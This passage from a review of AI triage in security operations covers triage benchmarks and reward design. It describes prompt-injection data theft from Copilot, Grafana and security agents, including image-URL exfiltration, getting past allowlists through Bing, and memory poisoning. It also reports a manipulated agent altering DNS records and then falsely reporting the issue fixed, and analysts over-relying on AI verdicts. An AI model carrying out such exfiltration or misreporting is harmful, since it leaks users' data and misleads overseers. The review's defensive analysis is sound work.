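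On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the other methods sent 8.5% to 14.0%. Processing each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, compared with roughly 2 cents for the cheapest method.

This improvement in recall probably came from how the Strategist searched. Its instructions were to treat an empty result as a gap in the evidence, and AIDA made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before sending one to an analyst. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have helped. The separate judging step does not explain the improvement. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, but all 31 were false alarms and none were missed attacks. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the Strategist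 and Executor alone caught as many attacks as the full procedure (92.6%) with less than a fifth of the text processing.

The attack alerts were unusually easy to separate from the harmless ones. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts. Someone who knew this could have sent every alert from those two rules to an analyst, closed the rest, and caught two more attack alerts than AIDA with no false alarms. AIDA caught only one of the five attack alerts from other rules.

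The results from a second recording, which included password cracking and data theft, are more reassuring. AIDA caught 95% of the attack alerts, though there were only about 20. In the one case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge worked from the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the Strategist's verdict.

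AIDA's results also depend on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that organisations can run themselves, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts. GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model, caught 61% of the attacks, and Llama 3.1 8B caught 9%. Gemma 4 31B caught all the attacks but raised many false alarms.

Some alerts can't be resolved from logs. In three of AIDA's seven misses, the log lines differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving the system records of account roles, approved maintenance and planned changes, which could show whether anyone expected the activity, but they have not tested this.

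### Limiting what the model may close

AIDA lets a model decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Canale instead recommends a system that takes some decisions away from the model. The detection software gives each alert a risk score between 0 and 1. Alerts that score 0.9 or more go straight to an analyst, as do rare and severe ones. The model may close the others only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9.

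In three two-day simulations, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached an analyst regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 left at least one alert open for each of the other 25, and it reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that showed an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In three new simulations, run after Canale had settled the design, the model closed every alert for four attacks.

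Better detection accounts for much of the improvement. In one simulation, recall with Gemini 4 was 37% when simple detection software supplied the alerts and 67% when the software also linked related people, devices and accounts. But a triage model can't catch attacks that never raise an alert, and the system as a whole found only 14 of 81 attacks of types that the detection rules had not been tuned for, compared with 113 of 128 familiar ones.

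A rule based on the model's confidence is only as reliable as its confidence scores. Canale also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do the triage. Its confidence score was 0.9 for every answer because every training example used that score, so the rule never stopped it from closing anything. In the same three simulations, one version of this model lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict.

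Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, had the unwanted effect of rewarding the model for closing some alerts that had a substantial chance of being attacks. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert for review earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If *p* is the probability of an attack, closing the alert earns an average of (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, while sending it for review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4, so the model would gain by closing an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

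Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts for attack types it had never seen. The figure rose in all six training runs, to between 43% and 86%. Canale considers the reward a plausible cause of the increase but could not test this directly. An organisation that rewards a tool mainly for reducing the alert queue could create the same incentive.

### Assurances from other tools

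Triage models often read the conclusions of other software, such as an antivirus report that a file is clean. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models check such statements. The models looked for vulnerabilities in code rather than sorting alerts, but this task let the researchers change one statement while keeping everything else the same.

The test used pairs of functions, one with a known vulnerability and the other with that vulnerability repaired. The model received each function with notes from static analysis software, which examines code without running it. Some notes included a false claim that the vulnerable code had a safety check, and others included a false claim that the repaired code lacked one. The code the model received was enough to show that both claims were false.

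False assurances did more damage than false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced the share of vulnerabilities found by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-Flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-Max, all models from 2026. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model setups. In some setups they increased it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

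DeepSeek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim in a separate call, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could check the assurances but usually had not. Liu and Gao suggest that a warning gives the model something to look for, whereas it takes an assurance as a reason to stop looking. In ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1 seems to have treated empty searches much like assurances.

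The effect was not universal. Kimi K2.6 labelled nearly every function vulnerable, and neither kind of false note changed that much.

Changing the instructions did not reliably help. When Liu and Gao presented the assurances as claims to verify, accuracy on functions with false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On a new set of functions, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which may have been chance. They got better results by checking each note in a separate call, then showing the model which notes the code contradicted. This raised DeepSeek-chat's accuracy on new functions from 54% to 66%. Qwen-Plus improved from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

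This suggests that in alert triage, a "clean" result from another tool needs at least as much checking as a warning, although none of these studies tested that with real security alerts.

### Overrated vulnerabilities

Models can also make the opposite error. Triage also means deciding which known vulnerabilities to repair first. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' answers on 384 real vulnerabilities with official US government assessments. The models tested, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, are all old by now.

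The models used a decision method with four questions: whether attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, whether they could automate the attack, how much control or information it would give them, and how much harm it would do to the organisation and to people. The answers lead to one of four recommendations, from monitoring the vulnerability to fixing it immediately.

All four models overrated the urgency of vulnerabilities more often than they underrated it. Gemini did best, with about 22,200 correct recommendations and 11,900 that were too urgent. The other three overrated urgency more often than they rated it correctly.

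The official assessments leave the fourth question open because its answer depends on the organisation. Al Haddad and colleagues therefore supplied descriptions of a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre. The same vulnerability can be an emergency in the power plant and a minor problem in the leisure centre, so a model that knows only the technical description lacks some of the information it needs to answer.

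GPT-4o mini also overrated threats in the alert test by Jajodia and colleagues, where it called 34 of 80 false alarms real attacks. Overrating is safer than closing a real attack, but it uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. If a model marks most vulnerabilities as urgent, the security team still has to decide which ones to repair first.

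## What a manipulated assistant can leak

A wrong verdict mostly harms the case in question. The damage can spread much further if the assistant can also read the organisation's mail, files and logs, because text an attacker plants in one email may cause the assistant to send out the contents of others.

An office assistant usually works with the permissions of the employee using it. It can open any file she can, and the company's systems treat its requests as hers. This avoids setting up separate access, but an attacker who controls the assistant's instructions gets the employee's access without needing her password. An analyst's assistant would be a particularly good target because analysts can often read other people's mail, and the SOC's incident records show which attacks the team has noticed.

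### How data gets out

Data theft through an assistant takes three steps:

1. The assistant receives untrusted input, such as a stranger's email, a web page or a link that contains a prompt.
2. It uses its access to find private data.
3. It sends the data somewhere the attacker can read it.

A manipulated assistant can send data to an attacker by putting it in a web address. Suppose the assistant finds the code 4821 in an email and adds a picture to its answer, with an address on the attacker's server that ends in "4821". To display the picture, the browser requests that address, and the attacker's server logs it even if the picture doesn't exist.

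Blocking any one of these steps prevents the theft. A chatbot with no access to private data can still give a wrong answer about a malicious page, but it has little to leak.

### SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

*SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security vendor Varonis, describes all three steps in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The flaw was in Copilot's search function, which looks through a user's email, calendar and stored files.

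The untrusted input was a link that could open Copilot's search page with a query already filled in. Copilot ran that query as a prompt without waiting for the user, so an attacker could put a prompt in a link and send it to an employee. Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, link filters were unlikely to block it.

SearchLeak replaced the user's question with the attacker's instructions, unlike indirect prompt injection. Telling the model to distrust emails and web pages would not have helped, because nothing showed that the prompt came from someone other than the user.

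After the click, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the URL of an image in its answer. Varonis bypassed both of Microsoft's safeguards against this.

One safeguard converted the finished answer so that the browser would display any code in it as plain text. But Copilot shows an answer while the model is still writing it, and the browser processes each piece as it arrives, so the browser requested the picture before the safeguard ran. A vendor can avoid this by cleaning each piece before the browser receives it, or by checking the whole answer before showing any of it, which makes the user wait.

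The other safeguard was a list of sites the page could load pictures from. The attacker's site wasn't on the list, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was. Bing can look up a picture at an address that someone supplies. Varonis had the browser give Bing the attacker's address with the stolen text in it. Bing's servers could then request that address because the list restricted only the browser.

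The prompt Varonis published extracts an email's subject line, which can be enough to break into an account because some services put sign-in codes there. Varonis also says salary data and acquisition plans could leak. That is plausible given Copilot's access, but the company's written account doesn't show anyone extracting them.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, rates the flaw as critical and records no exploitation. Microsoft had already fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

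### Reprompt and CoSnitch

Varonis found two similar flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for individuals, and described them in *Reprompt* (January 2026) and *CoSnitch* (August 2026). Reprompt's dates in the table come from BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*.

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Copilot Personal |
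| Clicks needed to steal data | One | One | One |
| Data within reach | Personal details, location, past conversations and recently used files | Email, calendar, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive | Connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive accounts, past conversations and saved memories |
| Fix | 13 January 2026, after a report on 31 August 2025 | By 4 June 2026 | 18 August 2026, after a report in December 2025 |
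| Evidence of real use | Varonis mentions none | Microsoft records none | Microsoft records none, and Varonis has seen none |

Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Varonis later found that a prompt in a link also worked in that product.

Unlike SearchLeak, Reprompt worked because Copilot removed sensitive information only from the first web request. Varonis instructed Copilot to do everything twice, and in one test it removed a secret phrase from the first request but sent it in the second. The theft continued even after the user closed the Copilot tab. The attacker's server could also answer each request with a new instruction, such as to send the user's location next. An investigator who had only the original link therefore could not tell what the attacker had taken.

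Varonis found CoSnitch by questioning Copilot about itself. The researchers asked why a link could not run a prompt automatically and kept rephrasing the question until Copilot named an undocumented setting that allowed it. A prompt run this way could search the user's connected accounts and send out the results through Copilot's ordinary function for fetching web pages. In a test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password.

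CoSnitch also included a weakness that directly affects AI verdicts. Copilot can save information about a user and use it in later conversations. When a user asked it to summarize a web page containing a hidden instruction, Copilot saved the instruction to this memory, where it would stay until the user deleted it, even if they changed their password. In one demonstration, Varonis used a planted memory to make Copilot say that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. One malicious page could therefore distort an answer about an unrelated topic weeks later.

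It is hard to know how reassuring the lack of known attacks is. CoSnitch remained open for about eight months after Varonis reported it. Microsoft also credits two other people for the flaw, including one of its own employees, so Varonis may not have been the only one to find it. Varonis claims the theft looks like Copilot's normal web traffic and that the memory change leaves no log entry a security tool would flag. If so, victims would have little to notice, but Varonis sells monitoring products and benefits from that claim. Microsoft is better placed to check because it runs the service, but it doesn't explain in its entry how it reached its answer.

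Some attacks of this kind don't need a click. EchoLeak, an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, only required the victim to receive a malicious email, according to UNU's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The security company Radware found a similar flaw in ChatGPT when users connected it to their email. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT send out private data before the user had seen the message. OpenAI has fixed this flaw. These cases matter for triage because an agent that examines reported emails has to open messages from attackers, and does so automatically.

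### Evidence from security products

No one appears to have published a demonstration of the whole chain, from planted text to stolen data, in an assistant built for a SOC, such as Security Copilot or the AI features from SIEM vendors Splunk and Elastic. The complete thefts described above all involved general assistants, but security products have had flaws that affect single steps of the chain.

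Splunk (2026) disclosed in June that its AI Toolkit did not restrict its agents' outbound requests to approved sites by default. A user with few privileges could make the toolkit contact an attacker's server and possibly send data to it. In August, Splunk (2026) fixed another flaw in the toolkit, which let such users run searches with system-level privileges through the history of past agent runs. Both flaws are ordinary access-control mistakes that can be exploited only with a Splunk account, and neither advisory mentions prompt injection. But if an attacker's text reaches an agent that can contact any site, the attacker could use the agent to send data out.

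LevelBlue's published tests with planted log text produced only false summaries, although LevelBlue says a real attacker would go on to steal data. Seymour went further in *Poisoning the SOC*, tracing planted text through a production SIEM to the agents that read its logs. His abstract for the DEF CON 34 security conference lists attacker-directed tool use among the possible effects but names no product and gives no results.

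The nearest complete case is GrafanaGhost, a flaw in the AI assistant of Grafana, a program that displays measurements and logs from an organisation's systems. The security company Noma found that instructions on a web page could make the assistant send data to an attacker while someone was browsing logs. The data left through an image, as in SearchLeak. Grafana fixed the flaw but disputes its severity. According to daily.dev, Grafana says the attack needed significant user interaction and that the assistant warned the user, while Noma says the attack took fewer than two steps and gave no visible warning. An executive at another security vendor told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the exposed data could include financial metrics and the state of an organisation's infrastructure.

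Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports two flaws in Google's Gemini products, both now fixed. Planted log text could influence Gemini Cloud Assist, and a separate flaw in Gemini's browsing tool exposed users' saved information and location. The flaws were in different tools, so together they don't show that planted log text could make a log assistant leak private data.

An agent that can change settings may expose private data without reading it. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) describes an attack by Tenet Security on agents that review blocked web requests. Cloudflare's firewall blocks the attacker's request but records its text word for word. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the planted text makes the agent change the company's DNS records, which determine where its web traffic and email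 go. The agent then reports the problem as solved, and the attacker can receive the company's future email.

Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code on a setup that Cloudflare recommends. Claude Code is a coding agent, not a SOC product, but reviewing blocked requests is normal SOC work. Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable is much weaker. It seems to be based on how many of those companies use the affected platforms, which doesn't show how many let an agent change their settings.

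Tenet also tested a related attack outside the laboratory by sending false error reports to companies that use Sentry, a service that collects software errors. Coding assistants at more than 100 companies read the reports and then ran Tenet's test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026).

Criminals have at least tried prompt injection on AI security scanners. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that Google's Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, attributes these attempts to a group it calls UNC6780. The group also stole passwords and keys for AI services. It is unclear from the article whether prompt injection helped with those thefts.

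### Narrower permissions

The most dependable way to limit leaks is to restrict what the assistant can access. An assistant that checks reported emails needs the email and some information about its sender, but not the analyst's own mailbox or the company's salary files. With narrow permissions, an attack like SearchLeak might still control the assistant but would expose little of value.

Limiting the assistant's access can make it less useful. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* describes broad access as Microsoft 365 Copilot's core value. In triage, limited access can lead to missed attacks, as Canale found when the model lacked records of who used which device. A security team therefore has to find out which records improve verdicts before cutting access.

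Splunk's connector for AI tools allowed only approved search commands, but users could get around the restriction by placing one search inside another (Splunk, 2025).

Switching the assistant off removes the risk, but users lose its help. Splunk suggested that customers who could not update turn off its AI Toolkit, but warned that other search tools might stop working. Elastic's *Kibana 9.4.5, 9.5.1 Security Update (ESA-2026-115)* (2026) offered similar workarounds for a different kind of flaw, both of which removed the assistant for the affected users.

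### Blocked outbound requests

An organisation can instead let the assistant read private data but stop it from contacting outside sites. This would have blocked the picture in SearchLeak and the web request in CoSnitch.

A list of approved sites is less strict and easier to work with, but SearchLeak shows that an approved site can pass data on. Mandiant found the same weakness when it tested a company's internal assistant. The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it access to a GitHub account they controlled. The assistant copied the company's private code to that account. The company had approved GitHub, and its list did not distinguish between the company's own account and anyone else's.

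Blocking an assistant's outside requests is awkward in security work because analysts often need to examine the attacker's site. An assistant with no outside access can't open a suspicious link or look up an unfamiliar address in an online threat database. One compromise is to have a separate, isolated program open links exactly as they appear in the email, so that the assistant can't add stolen text to them. But an attacker could still supply ten links, one for each digit, and learn one digit of a code from the link the assistant chooses. To prevent this, the program would have to open all the links or let a person choose.

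### Approval for actions

Requiring human approval works best for rare actions with visible consequences. For example, an analyst who asked the assistant to review blocked requests would have good reason to refuse if it tried to change the company's email settings.

Human approval works less well for routine requests. In SearchLeak, the decisive action was loading a picture from a Microsoft site, and few products would require approval for that. If an agent handled 1,000 alerts a day and each needed a 30-second approval, the approvals would take more than eight hours. The organisation could require approval only for unusual actions, but a theft can consist entirely of usual ones. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of the security company Novee describes coding agents that approved a command because it looked safe and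 then published its output by default. Each step was acceptable by itself, but together they revealed secrets. An approval request therefore has to show the name of the action, what data the agent will send and who will be able to read it.

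## Experiments on whether analysts follow AI verdicts

Requiring a person's approval is useful only if that person is prepared to disagree with the AI. In 2025 Microsoft tested this by showing some professional analysts AI verdicts that included deliberate errors. Those analysts missed 46% of the phishing emails that the AI had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. Other experiments, mostly with people outside security, suggest that AI advice improves results on average but leads some people to abandon a correct answer.

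### Automation bias and justified reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of it in aviation and monitoring work: people act on wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A wrong verdict of "no action needed" can cause both errors, because an analyst who follows it looks no further.

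An analyst who follows a wrong verdict is not necessarily biased. Suppose a tool judges 95 of 100 emails correctly, and an analyst working alone judges 80 correctly. If she accepts every verdict, she makes five mistakes instead of 20, so accepting them is reasonable unless she can tell which five are wrong. She is over-relying on the tool only when she accepts a wrong verdict that the evidence in front of her would have exposed.

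*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior, which separates it from the feeling of trust. An analyst may distrust a tool and still accept its verdicts because she has 200 alerts left to check. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

To detect over-reliance, researchers need a comparison group that judges the same material without AI. If most unaided people catch an attack, the evidence was sufficient to detect it, and any extra misses among people who saw a wrong verdict are probably due to the verdict. Such experiments are rare in security. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how confidence scores and similar signals affect analysts' decisions. However, over-reliance was a central concern in Thurner and colleagues'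 interviews with 25 practitioners.

### Microsoft's phishing-triage trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, tested its Phishing Triage Agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company. About a quarter had less than a year's experience, and about a third had more than three years'. The test emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had found 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless.

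Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not malicious and could not go back to change an answer. For every email there was a folder with a screenshot, the underlying text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages and a safe copy of any attachment. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) received the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
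- The informed group (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. The emails that the agent had called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59 analysts) received the emails in the same order as the informed group but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to introduce mistakes. He reversed some verdicts and replaced their explanations with ones that fit the false verdicts. For example, he paired a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 with the explanation for a harmless email from Microsoft 365. He also made sure that no detail in the explanation obviously contradicted the email.

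Each set of 25 emails contained one attack that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly called malicious. The agent's verdicts on the other four attacks and 19 harmless emails were correct. It therefore appeared to catch four attacks in five, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's measurements on large samples. He told the informed group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

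Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Those who completed the work in good faith received between $35 and $85, depending on their combined ranking for speed and accuracy.

| Type of email | Analysts' answer | With AI verdicts | Without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that the agent called malicious | Malicious (correct) | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
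| Harmless email that the agent called harmless | Harmless (correct) | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless email that the agent called malicious | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Attack that the agent called harmless | Harmless (wrong) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI verdicts had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference was statistically significant only when the agent labeled an email harmless.

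The percentages for wrongly cleared attacks correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts in the informed group and 9 of 52 in the control group. Five in six unaided analysts caught these attacks, so the folders evidently contained enough evidence to identify them. Following the AI's verdicts did improve results on harmless emails, where the informed group raised far fewer false alarms.

### The claim that analysts did not rubber-stamp

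The paper's abstract states that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". This matches the results for emails the agent called malicious. The informed group also spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group, which suggests that they were checking. But the abstract does not mention the much higher miss rate for attacks the agent had cleared. The discussion omits the word "malicious" and makes the overly broad claim that analysts do not simply rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts.

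Even the narrower claim has limited support, because each analyst saw only one harmless email with a wrong "malicious" verdict. The difference of six percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the verdicts may have had no effect on false alarms or may have increased them by as much as 25 points.

The analysts had good reason to treat the two verdicts differently, because Bono had told them that one was right 80% of the time and the other 95%. They may also have stopped looking because they were given an assurance, as language models seemed to do in Liu and Gao's tests.

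The order of the emails may have contributed too. The informed group always saw the wrongly cleared attack after the first five emails, four of which were attacks, and it was the only attack in the 20 emails that followed. The control group could see it at any point. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the informed group but without verdicts, so its miss rate would help to separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. Bono compares only the informed and control groups' miss rates for this attack.

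### When it pays to accept a "harmless" verdict

Readers can calculate from Bono's figures whether the informed group's deference was worthwhile on the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, though Bono does not do so himself. Nineteen of these emails were harmless and worth one point each, and one was an attack worth four points.

- Without AI, the expected score is 19 × 0.65 + 4 × 0.83, or about 15.7 points.
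- With AI verdicts, it is 19 × 0.86 + 4 × 0.54, or about 18.5 points.

The AI verdicts helped overall because analysts avoided about four false alarms for every additional 0.3 of an attack they missed. This advantage shrinks as *m*, the share of cleared emails that are attacks, grows. The gain per email from fewer false alarms is 0.21 × (1 − *m*), and the loss from missed attacks is 4 × 0.29 × *m*. The two are equal when *m* is about 15%. Above that, analysts without AI would score higher if each group's error rates stayed the same.

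An individual analyst could also have good reason to override her own suspicion. On average, the control group judged about 7.5 of these 20 emails malicious, but only about one in nine of those was the attack. Under the trial's scoring, calling an email malicious raises the expected score only if the chance of an attack is above one in five. An analyst who accepted the agent's verdict despite her doubts would therefore have scored higher on average, even though she would sometimes have missed an attack she could have caught.

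Whether this counts as over-reliance depends on how much harm a missed attack does. If the chance of an attack is one in nine, an analyst should trust her own suspicion when missing an attack would do more than about eight times the harm of a false alarm. Microsoft estimates that each reported email takes up to 30 minutes, so eight false alarms would take at most four hours of work. A phishing email that gives an intruder the finance director's password could easily do more harm than losing those hours, so the trial's four-to-one scoring probably makes deference look better than it is.

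The calculation also changes if attackers can cause false clearances. The 95% figure describes the agent's mistakes on ordinary emails. An attacker who finds wording that the agent reliably clears, like the false explanations that misled phishing detectors in tests by Koide and colleagues, can reuse it. If three more such emails were added to the 20 in the trial, attacks would make up 4 of 23, or 17%, and the unaided analysts would do better. The informed analysts would still believe that 95% of the clearances were right.

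A weak model can produce a similar result without any manipulation. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, 18% of all alerts came from attacks. GPT-4.1's error rates imply that attacks made up roughly 8% to 14% of the alerts it closed.

### Closing cleared emails unseen

In practice, analysts may never have the chance to disagree with a harmless verdict, because Microsoft's agent closes the emails it judges harmless. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol. He still asked the informed group to judge all 25 emails, then estimated the protocol's effect by combining their answers on the emails the agent judged malicious with the agent's own verdicts on the rest.

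By this estimate, analysts found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. Skipping the cleared emails accounted for 83% of the gain, and the verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17%. The estimate uses the agent's perfect record on the 93 emails and their original share of attacks. If the agent caught 80% of attacks, 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were correct, and attacks made up 20% of the emails, the ratio would fall to 3.1.

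The effect on missed attacks depends even more on the agent. With a perfect agent, recall rose from 79% to 88%. With the 80% agent, it was 70%, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant after adjustment for experience. Bono concludes that the productivity gains do not reduce protection, but the trial was too small to show that recall stayed the same. An agent that passes on only 80% of attacks also limits recall to 80%, however careful the analysts are.

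Bono argues for closing these emails without analyst review. He reasons that analysts who know the verdict are likely to agree with it, so having them review the emails takes a lot of time and achieves little. The trial's scoring supports him as long as the agent makes few mistakes. The table extends the calculation above to different numbers of attacks among 20 cleared emails, again assuming the analysts' error rates stay the same.

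| Attacks among 20 cleared emails | All closed unseen | Reviewed by analysts who know the verdict | Reviewed by analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 points | 18.5 points | 15.7 points |
| 2 | 18.0 points | 19.8 points | 18.3 points |
| 3 | 17.0 points | 21.1 points | 21.0 points |
| 4 | 16.0 points | 22.4 points | 23.7 points |

Closing everything without looking at it takes no time and gives the best score when there is one attack, but the worst score when there are two. The policy therefore relies on the agent's error rate staying low even when attackers are trying to raise it.

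The main objection is that once the agent has closed an attack, no person can catch the mistake. The informed analysts were less careful with emails the agent had cleared, but they still caught 54% of the attacks among those emails. If they had reviewed every email, they would have caught about 81% of all attacks instead of 70%. This is a substantial benefit, and Bono understates it when he says there is little to gain from showing analysts the cleared emails.

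Reviewing the emails the agent closes also takes substantial work. Suppose again that employees report 1,000 emails and the agent closes 865 of them, including 10 attacks. At the trial's rates, analysts who knew the verdicts would find about five of the attacks and raise about 120 false alarms, while analysts without AI would find about eight and raise about 300. Many organisations would reasonably decide that either kind of review is too much work.

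Analysts could instead judge a random sample of the closed emails without seeing the verdicts, which would take less time. This would miss most individual attacks but show whether the agent's error rate had changed. In this example, about one attack in a sample of 100 would be normal. If attacks rose to 15% of the closed emails, the analysts would find about a dozen in the sample, even if they missed attacks at the same rate as the control group.

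### Earlier trials of Security Copilot

Microsoft's earlier trials measured average benefits and could not have shown this effect. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave 147 security professionals and 149 novices a simulated investigation, with or without Copilot. Participants answered questions about scripts, the facts of an incident and the right response, and wrote a summary. Copilot raised the professionals' accuracy by 7% and the novices' by 35%. At equal accuracy, professionals were 23% faster and novices 26% faster. Edelman (2024), in *Selected Copilot Experiments*, reports a 44% accuracy gain for novices, apparently from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

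The researchers planted no wrong advice in this trial and did not report what users did when Copilot was wrong. The scoring could also miss such errors, because the researchers did not ask the language model that scored the summaries to look for unsupported claims. Participants were free to copy Copilot's summary, so they could include an invented detail without losing points for content. The model checked how many of 15 key facts each summary contained, and professionals with Copilot included about 7, compared with 4.7 for those without it.

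Users' impressions of how much time they saved were not reliable either. Novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only five minutes longer. Part of this gap arose because many people in the control group seem to have given up and guessed.

A later trial had similar results. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, tested 181 freelancers on tasks such as finding out why an employee could not sign in. Those with Copilot were 35% more accurate and, at equal accuracy, took 30% less time. Like the earlier trial, this one did not measure responses to wrong advice.

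Microsoft has also compared records from customers' live operations before and after they adopted its AI tools, though other changes at those organisations could explain the differences. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that adoption was associated with a 30% reduction in the average time to resolve an incident. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) found that incidents were also less likely to be reopened after adoption. The reopening rate is the closest of these measures to an error rate, but an attack closed by mistake counts as a success unless staff notice the error.

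### Confident answers in the CSIRO study

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied what people do when an assistant disagrees with them. None of the 58 participants was a professional security analyst. Thirty-four people judged whether emails were phishing, and 24 people with a computer science background judged whether network traffic records showed an intrusion. A few people did both.

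Each participant judged some examples alone and others while chatting with an assistant. The phishing assistant used Llama 2 7B and the intrusion assistant used GPT-4, both models from 2023. In pilot tests, overly agreeable models had biased people's decisions, so the researchers instructed the assistants to reach independent conclusions and justify them.

| Task | Recall alone | Recall with the assistant | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers made wrong | Correct advice ignored |
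|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 91% | 94% | 14 | 3 | 8 |
| Network intrusions | 59% | 75% | 14 | 5 | 6 |

In total, the assistants' advice led people to correct 28 wrong answers and change 8 correct answers to wrong ones. People ignored correct advice 14 times, so under-reliance was a problem too. These counts don't show that people were good at recognising bad advice, because they received little of it. Only 9% of the phishing assistant's answers and 13% of the intrusion assistant's were wrong, though others were inconclusive.

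In the phishing task, the odds that participants followed the assistant's advice were nearly five times as high when it was phrased confidently as when it was phrased more tentatively (p = 0.026). Tariq and colleagues conclude that confident wording can help people when the advice is right and amplify their errors when it is wrong.

However, the researchers did not assign the wording at random. The assistant may have used more confident wording for obvious phishing emails, which participants would have recognised anyway. Settling the question would require giving different people the same advice about the same email and changing only how confidently it is worded.

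Practice may also explain part of the improvement in the intrusion task, because everyone did the unaided examples first. Newer models make different mistakes from Llama 2 and write more fluently, so acceptance rates could be higher or lower today.

### Employees who ask a chatbot for security advice

Help-desk callers and other employees usually know less about security than the people in these trials. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with help from what they believed was a new security chatbot. The five tasks, given in varying order, were choosing a password and configuring the firewall, antivirus software, encryption and screen lock. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice.

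Eight participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it, and three followed none. For example, the chatbot recommended passwords of three or four characters on the grounds that modern practice no longer required long ones. It also advised people to run several antivirus programs at once, so that one could catch what another missed. Participants generally trusted that advice because the reasoning matched what they already believed. They were more suspicious when the chatbot told them to leave the laptop unencrypted or turn off the automatic screen lock.

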